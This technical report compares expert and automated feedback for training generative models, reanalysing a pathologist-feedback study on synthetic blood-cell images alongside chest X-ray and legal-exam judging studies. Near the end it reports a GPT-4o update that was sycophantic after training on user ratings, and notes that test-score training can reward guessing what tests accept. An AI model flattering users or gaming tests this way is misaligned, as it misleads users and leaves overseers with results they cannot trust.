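# Expert and automated feedback for training generative models: when expert judgement is worth its cost

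## How expert and automated feedback train a generative model

A generative model is a machine-learning system that learns from existing examples to produce new images, text, program code or molecules. Developers usually then improve it with feedback. Either a specialist, such as a pathologist or medicinal chemist, or a computer program judges a batch of its outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those rated better. Specialists have limited time, so developers have to decide which judgements need a specialist.

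### What imitation leaves wrong

In this report, the generator is the model being trained. A diffusion model, the usual kind for images, starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. It learns to do this by removing noise that the training program has added to real pictures. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (or word fragment) given the text so far, and writes by picking one after another. It is first trained to make a very large body of existing text as probable as possible.

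Both kinds learn by imitation, and imitation leaves errors even when every example is correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved this for language models by comparing generation with an easier task, telling valid statements from plausible errors. Any generator can double as a classifier for that task: count a statement as valid if the generator gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible errors. Now test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Its misclassification rate puts a floor under the generator's own error rate:

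$$\text{err}_{\text{generator}} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{classifier}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after the first stage of training. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny, and no pattern in the data helps with a date the model has hardly seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training documents, but it would then be a poor model of language.

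Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) write in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* that annotated medical image datasets typically hold only a few thousand images. A generator trained on so few images can learn the general look of a stained blood cell and still draw the wrong nucleus for the cell type. Sun and colleagues also argue that nobody can list every possible error in advance and write a penalty for each, which is the basic reason to ask someone who can recognise the errors on sight.

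### Where feedback comes from

An expert verdict is a specialist's judgement of one output, such as that a cell is implausible or that a molecule would fall apart. Specialists can also write expert criteria, which are requirements that a person or a model can apply to many outputs. Non-expert raters, usually paid annotators or ordinary users, can judge whatever takes no special training to see. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), human raters gave yes-or-no feedback on images that a model had made from prompts such as "two green dogs in a city", with up to 60 images per prompt.

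An automated signal is any score or verdict on an output that a machine computes without a person judging that output. It comes in several kinds:

- A classifier signal comes from a model trained to predict a label, such as the type of cell in a picture.
- A program can compare an output with a rule or a known result. It can check whether a maths answer is right, whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter G, or whether a piece of code passes its test suite.
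- A judge model is a language or vision-language model that scores outputs. It may work from a rubric, a weighted checklist of criteria for judging an answer to one prompt.

Feedback also varies in form. A rater can say yes or no, give a mark out of five, or pick the better of two outputs. Comparison is the most common form for language models, mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A comparison can train the model even when both answers are wrong, but a developer can't tell from comparisons alone whether any output is fit for use.

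Verdicts also become less useful as the generator changes. Lambert explains that preference data works best when it concerns outputs from the current generator or a closely related one, because different models tend to produce different outputs. A specialist who marked last year's outputs may therefore have to mark this year's as well. Written criteria probably stay useful for longer, since they describe the subject rather than one model's mistakes.

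*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces training on feedback to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which human annotators labelled pairs of behaviours from a system learning by trial and error. In 2022 Bai and colleagues had a language model supply the labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied those for helpfulness. By 2024 Lee and colleagues were taking scores directly from an off-the-shelf language model during training. Cost drives much of this shift. Lambert puts serious collection of human preferences at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and many new projects use AI feedback instead.

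### Reward models stand in for the expert

A generator can produce more outputs than a specialist can review. Sun and colleagues asked their pathologist for a single yes or no on each image because a full checklist would have taken too long.

The usual remedy is a reward model, a model trained on collected verdicts to predict the verdict on new outputs. With yes-or-no verdicts the training is ordinary curve fitting. If $y$ is the verdict on output $x$ for request $c$ (1 for acceptable, 0 for not), the reward model $R$ adjusts its parameters to make the sum of $(y - R(x,c))^2$ small. Comparisons need one more step. The reward model gives each output a score $r$, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first output wins:

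$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_1) - r(c,x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters are equally likely to prefer either one. If one output scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that raters prefer it is about 88%. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the choices raters made. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore has no natural score that means "good enough".

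Zhong and colleagues classify judge models as a kind of reward model, and some developers do train their judges on preferences. The distinction is still useful for planning expert time, because a reward model needs a collection of verdicts before it can be used, whereas a judge model can start from written instructions.

A reward model can also score either the finished output or each step towards it. In mathematical reasoning, a reward model that scores only the final answer will give a high score to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Labelling every step would expose the bad reasoning, but Zhong and colleagues describe manual step labels as expensive and hard to scale.

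Once a reward model has been trained, the generator learns from that model's predictions of the expert's judgement. An experiment that compares "expert feedback" with "automated feedback" is therefore often comparing two models trained on different labels. One learned from a specialist's verdicts on generated images, including faulty ones. The other might be a classifier that learned cell types from real images, and a specialist may well have supplied those labels too. The two models differ in what their labels describe and in the images used to train them. A classifier trained only to identify cell types can confidently name the cell in an image with a fault that would make any haematologist reject it.

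### Four routes from a judgement to the generator

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model while it produces a picture. At each noise level $t$ the generator supplies a direction from the current noisy picture $x_t$ towards more probable pictures. The sampling program adds a second direction, which it gets from a classifier:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) + \omega\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\psi(c\mid x_t,t)$$

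Every step nudges the picture to make the classifier more confident that it shows class $c$. The sum follows from Bayes' rule, and with a perfect classifier and $\omega = 1$ it gives the correct direction for class $c$. Larger values of $\omega$ usually make pictures match the class more closely but reduce their variety. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the method works only at sampling time and doesn't change the generator's parameters, so strictly speaking it is steering, not training. Usage varies, however, and Sun and colleagues describe their classifier baseline as putting the classifier's gradient into the training objective. The classifier also needs its own training on noisy pictures at every noise level, and it may do badly on the noisiest.

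Test accuracy alone is a weak reason to trust a classifier as a guide, because guidance uses the slope of the classifier's output, which can be badly wrong even when the output itself is nearly right. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, constructed such cases by adding fine ripples to the true class probabilities. As the classifiers' prediction error shrank towards zero, the error in the guidance direction stayed the same or even grew without limit. For sufficiently smooth classifiers, they proved that if the prediction error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard gap between two probability distributions), is $\varepsilon^2$, then the mean squared guidance error is at most of order $d\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving that bound still requires a fourfold cut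 in the divergence.

Reward-weighted likelihood does change the generator. It keeps the original imitation objective and gives each generated example a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_s}\big[-R(x,c)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] + \beta_r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]$$

The first term trains the generator to imitate its own outputs in $D_s$ in proportion to their reward, and the second term, over the real examples in $D_r$, keeps it near the real data. An output with reward 0 drops out of the sum. The loss doesn't directly penalize bad outputs, but they become less likely as the probability of good ones rises. A cruder version ranks the outputs by reward, keeps the best and fine-tunes on those.

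The sign convention is worth checking before implementing this loss, because Sun and colleagues label an implausible image 1 but use the predicted label as the weight in their printed formula. Implemented as printed, the formula would train the generator towards the rejected images, so the weight has to be one minus the prediction. *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of synthetic skin-disease images, prints the weight correctly.

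Reinforcement learning on a score drops the fixed set of examples. The generator produces fresh outputs, receives a score $r$ for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

The second term penalizes the generator for moving away from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The score can come from a reward model, a judge model or a test suite's pass or fail result, because the method doesn't need a gradient from the scorer. But it does need scores for new outputs at every update. Hardly any specialist could score outputs that fast, so in practice this method uses automated scores.

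The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training pushes the generator towards high-scoring outputs. Lai and colleagues give the exact optimum, in which the new probability of an output is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$. If two outputs were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. If the score was slightly wrong about which was better, that small error determines nearly all of the generator's behaviour when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore makes over-optimisation more likely, which means training past the point where a rising automated score still means better outputs.

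Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, starts from the same optimum and works backwards. If a generator's probabilities imply a reward, one can write that reward in terms of the probabilities and put it straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is a loss on pairs, with $x_w$ the winner and $x_l$ the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

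Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor the preferred output over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen copy of the model does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that DPO uses the same preference data as the longer procedure, but without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Expert comparisons can therefore train the generator directly, provided there are enough of them.

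The formula is hard to apply directly to diffusion models because the probability of a finished picture depends on every path of denoising steps that could have led to it, and there are far too many to compute. Diffusion-DPO, the version for images, picks a noise level at random and compares how well the generator and its frozen copy remove noise at that level. It rewards the generator for improving on the copy more for the winning picture than for the losing one.

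### Who sets the criteria, who applies them, and what happens next

"Expert feedback" can refer to any of three separate choices: who decides what counts as a good output, who or what applies that standard to each output, and which training method uses the result to change the generator. An expert can help set the standard without applying it. The training method is an engineering choice that is compatible with almost any combination of the other two. The examples in the table are generic.

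| Task | Who sets the criteria | Who applies them to each output | How the result changes the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cell images, with expert verdicts | A pathologist | The pathologist for a sample, then a reward model | Reward-weighted likelihood |
| Synthetic cell images, with a classifier | Whoever chose and assigned the cell-type labels | The classifier | Classifier guidance |
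| Program code | The programmer who wrote the tests | The test suite | Reinforcement learning on pass or fail |
| Answers to medical questions | Doctors who write a rubric | A judge model | Reinforcement learning on the rubric score |
| Short stories | Each reader, by taste | Non-expert raters who compare pairs | Direct preference optimisation |

In a study by Wang and colleagues, an experienced dermatologist designed checklists covering the location, lesion type, shape and size, colour, and texture of each skin condition. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, applied them to every synthetic image and returned five yes-or-no marks. The researchers then used these marks to train the generator with two methods, reward-weighted likelihood and DPO, and DPO worked better. Both runs used the same dermatologist's criteria and judge model, so the expert's contribution cannot explain the difference.

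Many comparisons change more than the source of feedback. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the version with a pathologist used plausibility as its standard, while the version with a classifier used cell type. The training method also differed, as a reward model weighted the likelihood in the pathologist's version and the classifier's gradient entered the objective in the other. Either difference could partly explain a better result for the pathologist's version.

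## A pathologist's feedback compared with a classifier's on synthetic cell images

In 2023 Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback on the same image generator, one from a pathologist and one from a cell-type classifier. The pathologist's feedback helped far more. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so the scores are out of date, but the study is still a good example because its tables are detailed enough to check. After checking, the pathologist's feedback is still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

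### How the experiment worked

Haematologists diagnose blood cancers partly by sorting bone marrow cells into types under a microscope. Sun and colleagues took single-cell images from the archives of an academic medical centre, with type labels that haematopathologists had agreed on. The images covered 16 types, several of which are successive stages of the same cell line, such as the steps from a myeloid blast to a mature neutrophil, and even experienced haematologists find the sorting hard. Each type had 128 training images and 32 test images, all 64 × 64 pixels.

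The generator was a diffusion model that produces an image of a cell of the requested type. The researchers chose it after three alternatives did worse. A generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, never trained properly. A latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images, generated attractive cells, but most were the wrong type. Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image model, produced images in an artistic style that an expert couldn't recognise as bone marrow.

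The chosen generator then produced 3,936 images, and a pathologist marked each one as plausible or implausible for its type. There were seven criteria:

- cell size
- shape and size of the nucleus
- ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus)
- colour and consistency of the cytoplasm
- pattern of the chromatin (the DNA and protein inside the nucleus)
- inclusions
- granules

One fault was enough to fail an image. Sun and colleagues show some of the failures, including an eosinophil whose nucleus should have had two lobes and a mature red cell that wasn't red enough. These images had all scored well on standard automated measures of realism. The pathologist rejected 2,452 images (62%), including 86% of the basophils, a rare white cell.

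Sun and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these verdicts, which taught it to reject malformed cells. Its inputs were the requested cell type and a numerical summary of the image, which came from a network already trained to classify cell types. To teach the reward model to reject well-formed cells of the wrong type as well, they added examples that needed no pathologist. They paired each real image with a cell type picked at random and marked the pair implausible if the type was wrong, which happens 15 times in 16. They then fine-tuned the generator with reward-weighted likelihood, weighting each image by its predicted plausibility.

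For the automated comparison, they trained a separate classifier to identify the cell type in an image and added its gradient to the generator's training objective. This signal penalized images that didn't look like the cell type they were supposed to show.

### What each kind of feedback achieved

Sun and colleagues scored the generated images with three standard measures. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to some real image, so it measures realism. Recall and coverage both measure variety, as the share of real images that have a generated image close by. They differ in what counts as close. If $X_i$ are the $N$ real images, $Y_j$ the generated ones, and $r_k$ the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour of the same kind (real or generated), then

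$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{\exists j:\lVert X_i-Y_j\rVert\le r_k(Y_j)\},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{\exists j:\lVert X_i-Y_j\rVert\le r_k(X_i)\}$$

Recall draws its circles around the generated images, and coverage draws them around the real ones.

As a practical test, the researchers also trained a new cell-type classifier on generated images alone, 128 per type, and evaluated it on the 512 real images they had set aside. They reported its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most cells of each type and seldom puts other cells in that type.

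| Training images for the new classifier | Precision | Recall | Coverage | F1 on real cells | Share of F1 gap closed | Cells named correctly, of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no feedback | 68.06 | 52.00 | 56.98 | 60.33 | 0% | 314 |
| Generated, classifier feedback | 74.80 | 43.90 | 61.33 | 63.47 | 17% | 331 |
| Generated, pathologist's verdicts only | – | – | – | 71.80 | 61% | 365 |
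| Generated, pathologist's verdicts plus mismatched real pairs | 81.01 | 56.74 | 84.57 | 75.80 | 83% | 387 |
| Real | – | – | – | 79.03 | 100% | 405 |

The F1 gap between real images and images generated without feedback was 18.70 points. Classifier feedback narrowed it by 3.14 points, and the full version of the pathologist's feedback narrowed it by 15.47.

The last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. These range only from 95.17% to 97.39%, apparently because they average 16 yes-or-no questions, one for each cell type. When the classifier misnames a cell, it gets two questions wrong (the true type and the type it chose) and the other 14 right. Working backwards from this gives a whole number of cells in every row.

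Classifier feedback raised the count by 17 cells out of 512, which could easily be chance in a test this small. In their appendix, Sun and colleagues also give a second F1 of 56.8 for the generator without feedback, and they don't explain why it differs from the 60.3 in the main results. That difference is larger than the gain from classifier feedback, so it's doubtful that the feedback helped on this test.

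The full pathologist version beat the classifier version by 56 cells, which is nearly four standard errors if the two results are independent. A lucky choice of test images is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the researchers report a single figure for each condition and don't mention repeat runs.

If anything, the practical test should have favoured the classifier, because the test measures how well generated images teach cell types, and the classifier's feedback concerned only cell type.

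### Why a classifier trained on existing labels adds little

The classifier learned from cell-type labels, and the generator had already learned from the same kind of labels. If there are equally many cells of each type, a perfect classifier would compute

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)}{\sum_{c'}p(x\mid c')}$$

where $p(x\mid c)$ is the probability of image $x$ among real cells of type $c$. A perfect generator would already contain every term on the right-hand side, so the classifier could teach it nothing. Real generators are imperfect, and a classifier may pick up some differences between types that the generator missed. That probably explains the rise in precision from 68 to 75.

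The formula also explains how the classifier can pass an image with an implausible nucleus. If a fault makes an image a thousand times less likely under every cell type, the numerator and denominator both shrink by a factor of a thousand, and the classifier's answer doesn't change. A classifier of this kind has to choose among 16 types and can't answer "none of these". It can catch a fault that makes a cell look like a different type. For instance, a mature neutrophil without a lobed nucleus may look like an earlier stage of the same cell line. But one image the pathologist rejected apparently showed a mast cell whose only fault was being too dark. If it still looked more like a mast cell than like any of the other 15 types, the classifier would have passed it.

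Real cells near the border between two types have the opposite problem. When a generator already draws cells by type, adding classifier guidance with weight $\omega$ pushes it towards images in proportion to

$$p(x\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)^{\omega}$$

A classifier might assign probability 0.99 to a textbook neutrophil and 0.60 to an unusual but genuine one. Guidance then makes the textbook cell more likely relative to the unusual one, by a factor of 1.65 with $\omega = 1$ and about 7.4 with $\omega = 4$. As $\omega$ increases, typical cells become more common and unusual ones disappear, although a diagnostic classifier needs to be trained on both.

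Recall fell from 52 to 44 under classifier feedback, as this account predicts. But coverage rose slightly, from 57 to 61, so the loss of variety is less certain than the recall figure suggests. The two measures can disagree because recall is calculated from circles around generated images, and coverage from circles around real ones. A generated image far from all the others has a large circle, which may take in many real images by accident. If the classifier's feedback removed such stray images, recall would fall even if the generator still produced every kind of cell, and this may explain some of the drop. A weaker guidance setting might also have kept more variety, but Sun and colleagues don't report the strength they used.

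The pathologist's verdicts contained information that the type labels didn't, because they concerned the generator's own mistakes. They also raised both measures of variety, although the pathologist judged images one at a time and not for variety. A likely reason is that most of the original outputs were malformed. In a sample of a few hundred generated images, only the well-formed ones can lie close to real cells, so a generator that produces fewer malformed cells will cover more of the real ones.

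### How much of the lead came from the verdicts

The full pathologist version also used existing labels, because its mismatched real pairs came from cell types already on file and took no expert time. Without those pairs, F1 was 71.80, so the pathologist's verdicts closed about 61% of the gap to real data, which is a better figure to compare with the classifier's 17%. The lead over the classifier is then 34 cells out of 512 rather than 56, a little over two standard errors. Even this version didn't rely on the pathologist alone, since the reward model summarised images with a network trained on cell types.

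The mismatched pairs added 4.0 points of F1, which Sun and colleagues describe as slight, although it is more than the 3.1 points that classifier feedback gained over no feedback. Existing labels therefore seem to be worth a few points whether they are used for classifier feedback or for mismatched pairs, at least when the pairs are added to expert verdicts. The pairs are free, so they are worth adding for anyone who has already paid for expert verdicts.

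The training methods also differed. Existing labels produced gains of similar size through two different methods, whereas the pathologist's verdicts gained 11.5 points, which is some evidence that the difference in method wasn't decisive. The comparison is rough, because one of the label gains was measured from the original generator and the other from a generator that had already improved.

The researchers could have run a cleaner control by training the reward model on the mismatched real pairs alone and fine-tuning the generator in the same way, so that the two versions differed only in whether the pathologist's verdicts were included. A separate experiment on the number of verdicts included a condition with 0% of them, which might have been this control. However, the researchers don't make clear whether that condition used a reward model trained on the real pairs or was just the original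 generator.

Extra training may also have contributed. The reward-weighted loss includes a term for real images, so fine-tuning trained the generator further on them, while the generator without feedback got no extra training. Fine-tuning with equal weights on all generated images would have measured this effect. It was probably small next to 11.5 points, but the published results don't show whether it was.

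### The pathologist's ratings before and after

In a second round of ratings, Sun and colleagues asked an expert pathologist to mark 400 images drawn from the generator before it was fine-tuned with the pathologist's feedback and 400 drawn after, using the same method as in the first round. Each set had 25 images per cell type. The share of plausible images rose from 21% to 75%.

They didn't collect ratings for the classifier version. The rise shows that the pathologist's feedback worked by a pathologist's standard, but not that it worked better than the classifier's. Rating another 400 images would have settled this, with about a tenth as much labelling as they had already done.

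The starting figure of 21%, from the second round of labelling, is also odd, because in the first round the pathologist accepted 1,484 of 3,936 images from the same generator, or 38%. A different mix of cell types doesn't explain the gap, since weighting all 16 types equally still gives 37% for the first round. Chance doesn't explain it either, because the difference is more than six standard errors.

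The results for individual cell types don't fit well with the pathologist having become stricter overall, although that would explain the drop. Acceptance of myelocytes fell from 51% to 8%, while acceptance of mast cells, basophils and pronormoblasts rose slightly. The second round had only 25 images per type, so small changes mean little, but the fall for myelocytes is too big to dismiss. The pathologist's standard may have shifted for some types, or the two batches of images may have differed in some way the paper doesn't record.

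Sun and colleagues offer no explanation in the appendix. They mention "an expert pathologist" at each stage without saying whether it was the same person or whether anyone else checked the verdicts. They also don't say whether the pathologist knew which images came from the fine-tuned generator. Sun's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Deep Learning Across Healthcare Spectrums*, includes the study as a chapter and repeats the tables, but doesn't answer these questions either.

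How much this matters depends on the cause. If the pathologist was stricter in the second round, both sets of images faced the same stricter standard and the gain of 54 points is fair. If the pathologist knew which set was which, expectations could have lowered the first figure and raised the second. Measured from the first round's 38%, the gain would be about 38 points, which is still large. The share of plausible images would have doubled instead of more than tripling.

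The ratings also used the same standard that the reward model had learned. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the improvement as a sign that the generator learned the pathologist's preferences. The practical test on real cells is better evidence that learning those preferences was useful.

After fine-tuning, all 25 generated basophils passed, up from 16%, even though the pathologist had accepted only 29 basophils in the first round. A few good examples may have been enough, but a generator that drew nearly the same acceptable basophil 25 times would also have scored 100%. Sun and colleagues don't break recall or coverage down by cell type, so their results don't rule this out. Myelocytes had 131 accepted examples in the first round, but only 56% passed after fine-tuning, so the number of good examples doesn't predict the result for a given type.

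### Fewer verdicts and finer labels

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 10%, 50% and all of the pathologist's verdicts. F1 rose with each increase, and they report that even 10% of the verdicts, about 394 images or 25 per cell type, had a significant impact. They show the size of that gain only in a chart.

This may be the study's most useful result for planning. Sun and colleagues don't report how long the labelling took, but at ten seconds an image, all 3,936 verdicts would take about 11 hours and a tenth of them just over one. If the first hour of labelling brings a visible improvement, a team can start with a small batch and measure the gain before asking for more labels.

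The pathologist also supplied a distinction that no classifier could have learned from the existing labels. The dataset had a single class for mature neutrophils, which combined band neutrophils, with a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, and segmented neutrophils, with a nucleus of several lobes. Doctors often need to tell them apart because a high share of band cells can be a sign of acute infection. The pathologist labelled generated neutrophils as one or the other, and the researchers trained a new classifier on those labels and added its signal to the fine-tuning loss. Afterwards the generator could produce either subtype on request.

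The reported accuracy for the two subtypes was 71.88%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a test of 128 images in which 53 of 64 cells of one subtype and 39 of 64 of the other were identified correctly. The generator had clearly learned something about the difference between the subtypes, but the result is too weak for diagnosis.

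It might have been cheaper to ask the pathologist to sort the 128 real neutrophils in the training set by subtype. A generator trained on those labels might have learned the subtypes without any feedback on its own images. The study shows that an expert can add a missing category, but it doesn't show that judging generated images is the best way to do so.

### Chest X-rays and newer cell images

Expert feedback didn't help in a later study of chest X-rays. In *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, Prakash, Valanarasu and colleagues (2024) asked four radiologists to score about 200 sets of four generated images on a scale from 0 to 5, without telling them where the images came from. They fine-tuned the generator on these scores with direct preference optimisation, then trained a classifier to detect pneumonia. Its F1 was 0.110 when trained on a small set of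 real X-rays alone, 0.146 when they added images from the original generator and 0.118 when they added images from the fine-tuned one.

This is weak evidence that the feedback did harm. All three scores are very low, each is an average of two runs, and elsewhere in the paper real images score 0.095 in what appears to be the same setting. There is no sign of a benefit either. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the small number of radiologists.

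The match between feedback and task may matter more. Sun and colleagues' pathologist gave about 246 verdicts on each of the 16 cell types that the final test covered. The radiologists scored about 800 images for general quality across many findings, but the final test covered only pneumonia. The X-ray generator was also built on a model already trained on a large collection of X-rays and reports, so the radiologists may have had fewer serious faults to correct.

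An automated signal did no better in that study, though it was tested on a different dataset. The researchers used BiomedCLIP, a model that measures how well a medical image matches a caption, to select the 10% of images that best matched their disease label. Fine-tuning the generator on these images gave an F1 of 0.290, compared with 0.289 for the original generator. Training the final classifier on only the selected images lowered F1 to 0.258. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the volume and diversity of the images still matter, which fits the explanation that a classifier's preference for typical examples can reduce variety.

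Generative models have also become much better at producing realistic cell images. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, a generative adversarial network was trained on marrow smears from 1,538 people, and eight haematologists correctly told its images from real ones 63% of the time. In *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024), ten specialists with 1 to 34 years of experience took a harder test, in which they judged whether each of 288 images was real and also named the cell type. Half of the images were synthetic. The Pathologist's *Smarter Digital Morphology Triage* (2026) reports that the synthetic cells from that paper's model, CytoDiffusion, were difficult to distinguish from real ones.

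Tissue image generation has made similar progress. In *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025), a pathologist did little better than chance at spotting synthetic images. The nuclei in 20 synthetic prostate images scored 3.85 on average, compared with 3.90 for those in 20 real images.

Looking real is a different standard from being correct for a given cell type, so these results can't be compared directly with the 21% or 38% that Sun and colleagues found. But an obviously wrong nucleus would be noticeable in either test. A pathologist would probably reject far fewer than 62% of the images from one of these newer generators, and would find fewer faults for it to learn from in each hour of marking.

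Rare cells are the likely exception. *CytoDiff* (2025), a study of synthetic white blood cells, identifies fine detail in rare types with few real samples as a remaining weakness. Sun and colleagues started with similarly few images, 128 per type. A pathologist's verdicts on generated cells are most likely to be worth the time when samples are this scarce.

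## Which errors experts catch and which errors automated checks catch

The pathologist's verdicts on synthetic blood cells were useful mainly because they covered faults that the cell-type labels didn't. In general, a second kind of feedback is only as useful as the information it adds to the first.

### How much a second signal adds

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are flawed. An automated check finds 120 of the flaws, and an expert who examines all 1,000 outputs finds 150. If $A$ is the set of flaws the check finds and $E$ the set the expert finds, the expert adds

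$$|E\setminus A| = |E| - |E\cap A|$$

Of the 200 flaws, the automated check finds 120 and the expert finds 150. The number found by both, $|E\cap A|$, is at most 120, because the check finds only 120. It is at least 70, because 120 and 150 add up to 70 more than the total number of flaws. The expert therefore finds between 30 and 80 flaws that the check misses. If the two err independently, the expert finds 75% of the 80 flaws the check misses, which is 60.

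| Overlap | Flaws both find | Expert adds to the check | Check adds to the expert | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 120 | 30 | 0 | 150 |
| Independent errors | 90 | 60 | 30 | 180 |
| As small as possible | 70 | 80 | 50 | 200 |

An expert who found only 80 flaws could be more useful than this one if the check had missed all 80. Overall agreement between expert and check is also a poor guide to how much the expert adds, since most outputs are sound and both will pass them. The direct way to find the overlap is to have both judge the same sample and look at the flaws that only one of them found.

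An expert who wrongly rejects 5% of 800 sound outputs discards 40 good ones, which may outweigh the benefit of catching additional flaws if those flaws are trivial.

Assuming that experts and automated checks miss errors independently is probably optimistic in most cases, because a subtle flaw is hard for either to spot. Teams can also lose that independence by showing the expert the machine's verdict first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who sees a persuasive explanation from an AI might always defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict together with its evidence or its confidence. Seeing two contrasting verdicts seemed to help.

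*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, in a set of 122 low-confidence items, one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right. On the items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. A human check can add something only on the items the AI gets wrong, so it seems safer for experts to record their own verdict before they see the automated one.

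### Faults that no check was looking for

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and a small trial suggested users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

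None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could pass them all. The user trial was hardly independent of the training, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI thinks those ratings favoured agreeable answers, so asking similar users whether they liked the result was likely to favour such answers again.

The testers' warning was vague, though. Some were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote this case up because it went wrong. It doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which would help show how far to trust such hunches.

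Experts can also notice that a task can't be done as asked. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives a model real problems from open-source software and runs tests on its solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. In a separate analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that the tasks come from long exchanges between programmers, so the problem description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. Some tests are also too strict because a programmer wrote them to validate one particular change.

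A failed test doesn't show whether the code or the task is at fault, so someone has to read the task to find out. Training on test scores doesn't reward the generator for pointing out that a request makes no sense, but may reward it for guessing what the tests will accept. Models can do some of the reading needed to find faulty tasks, and OpenAI notes that flaws in evaluations have become easier to detect.

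### A legal exam marked twice

Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership sit an exam in which they write a judgment from a description of a case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on this exam: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. The models had one attempt and the same time limit as human candidates, but unlike the humans, they could search statutes and past rulings.

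The official examining committee marked the judgments by its usual standards. GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis. Each cell below shows the examiners' mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
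| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of the reasoning (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
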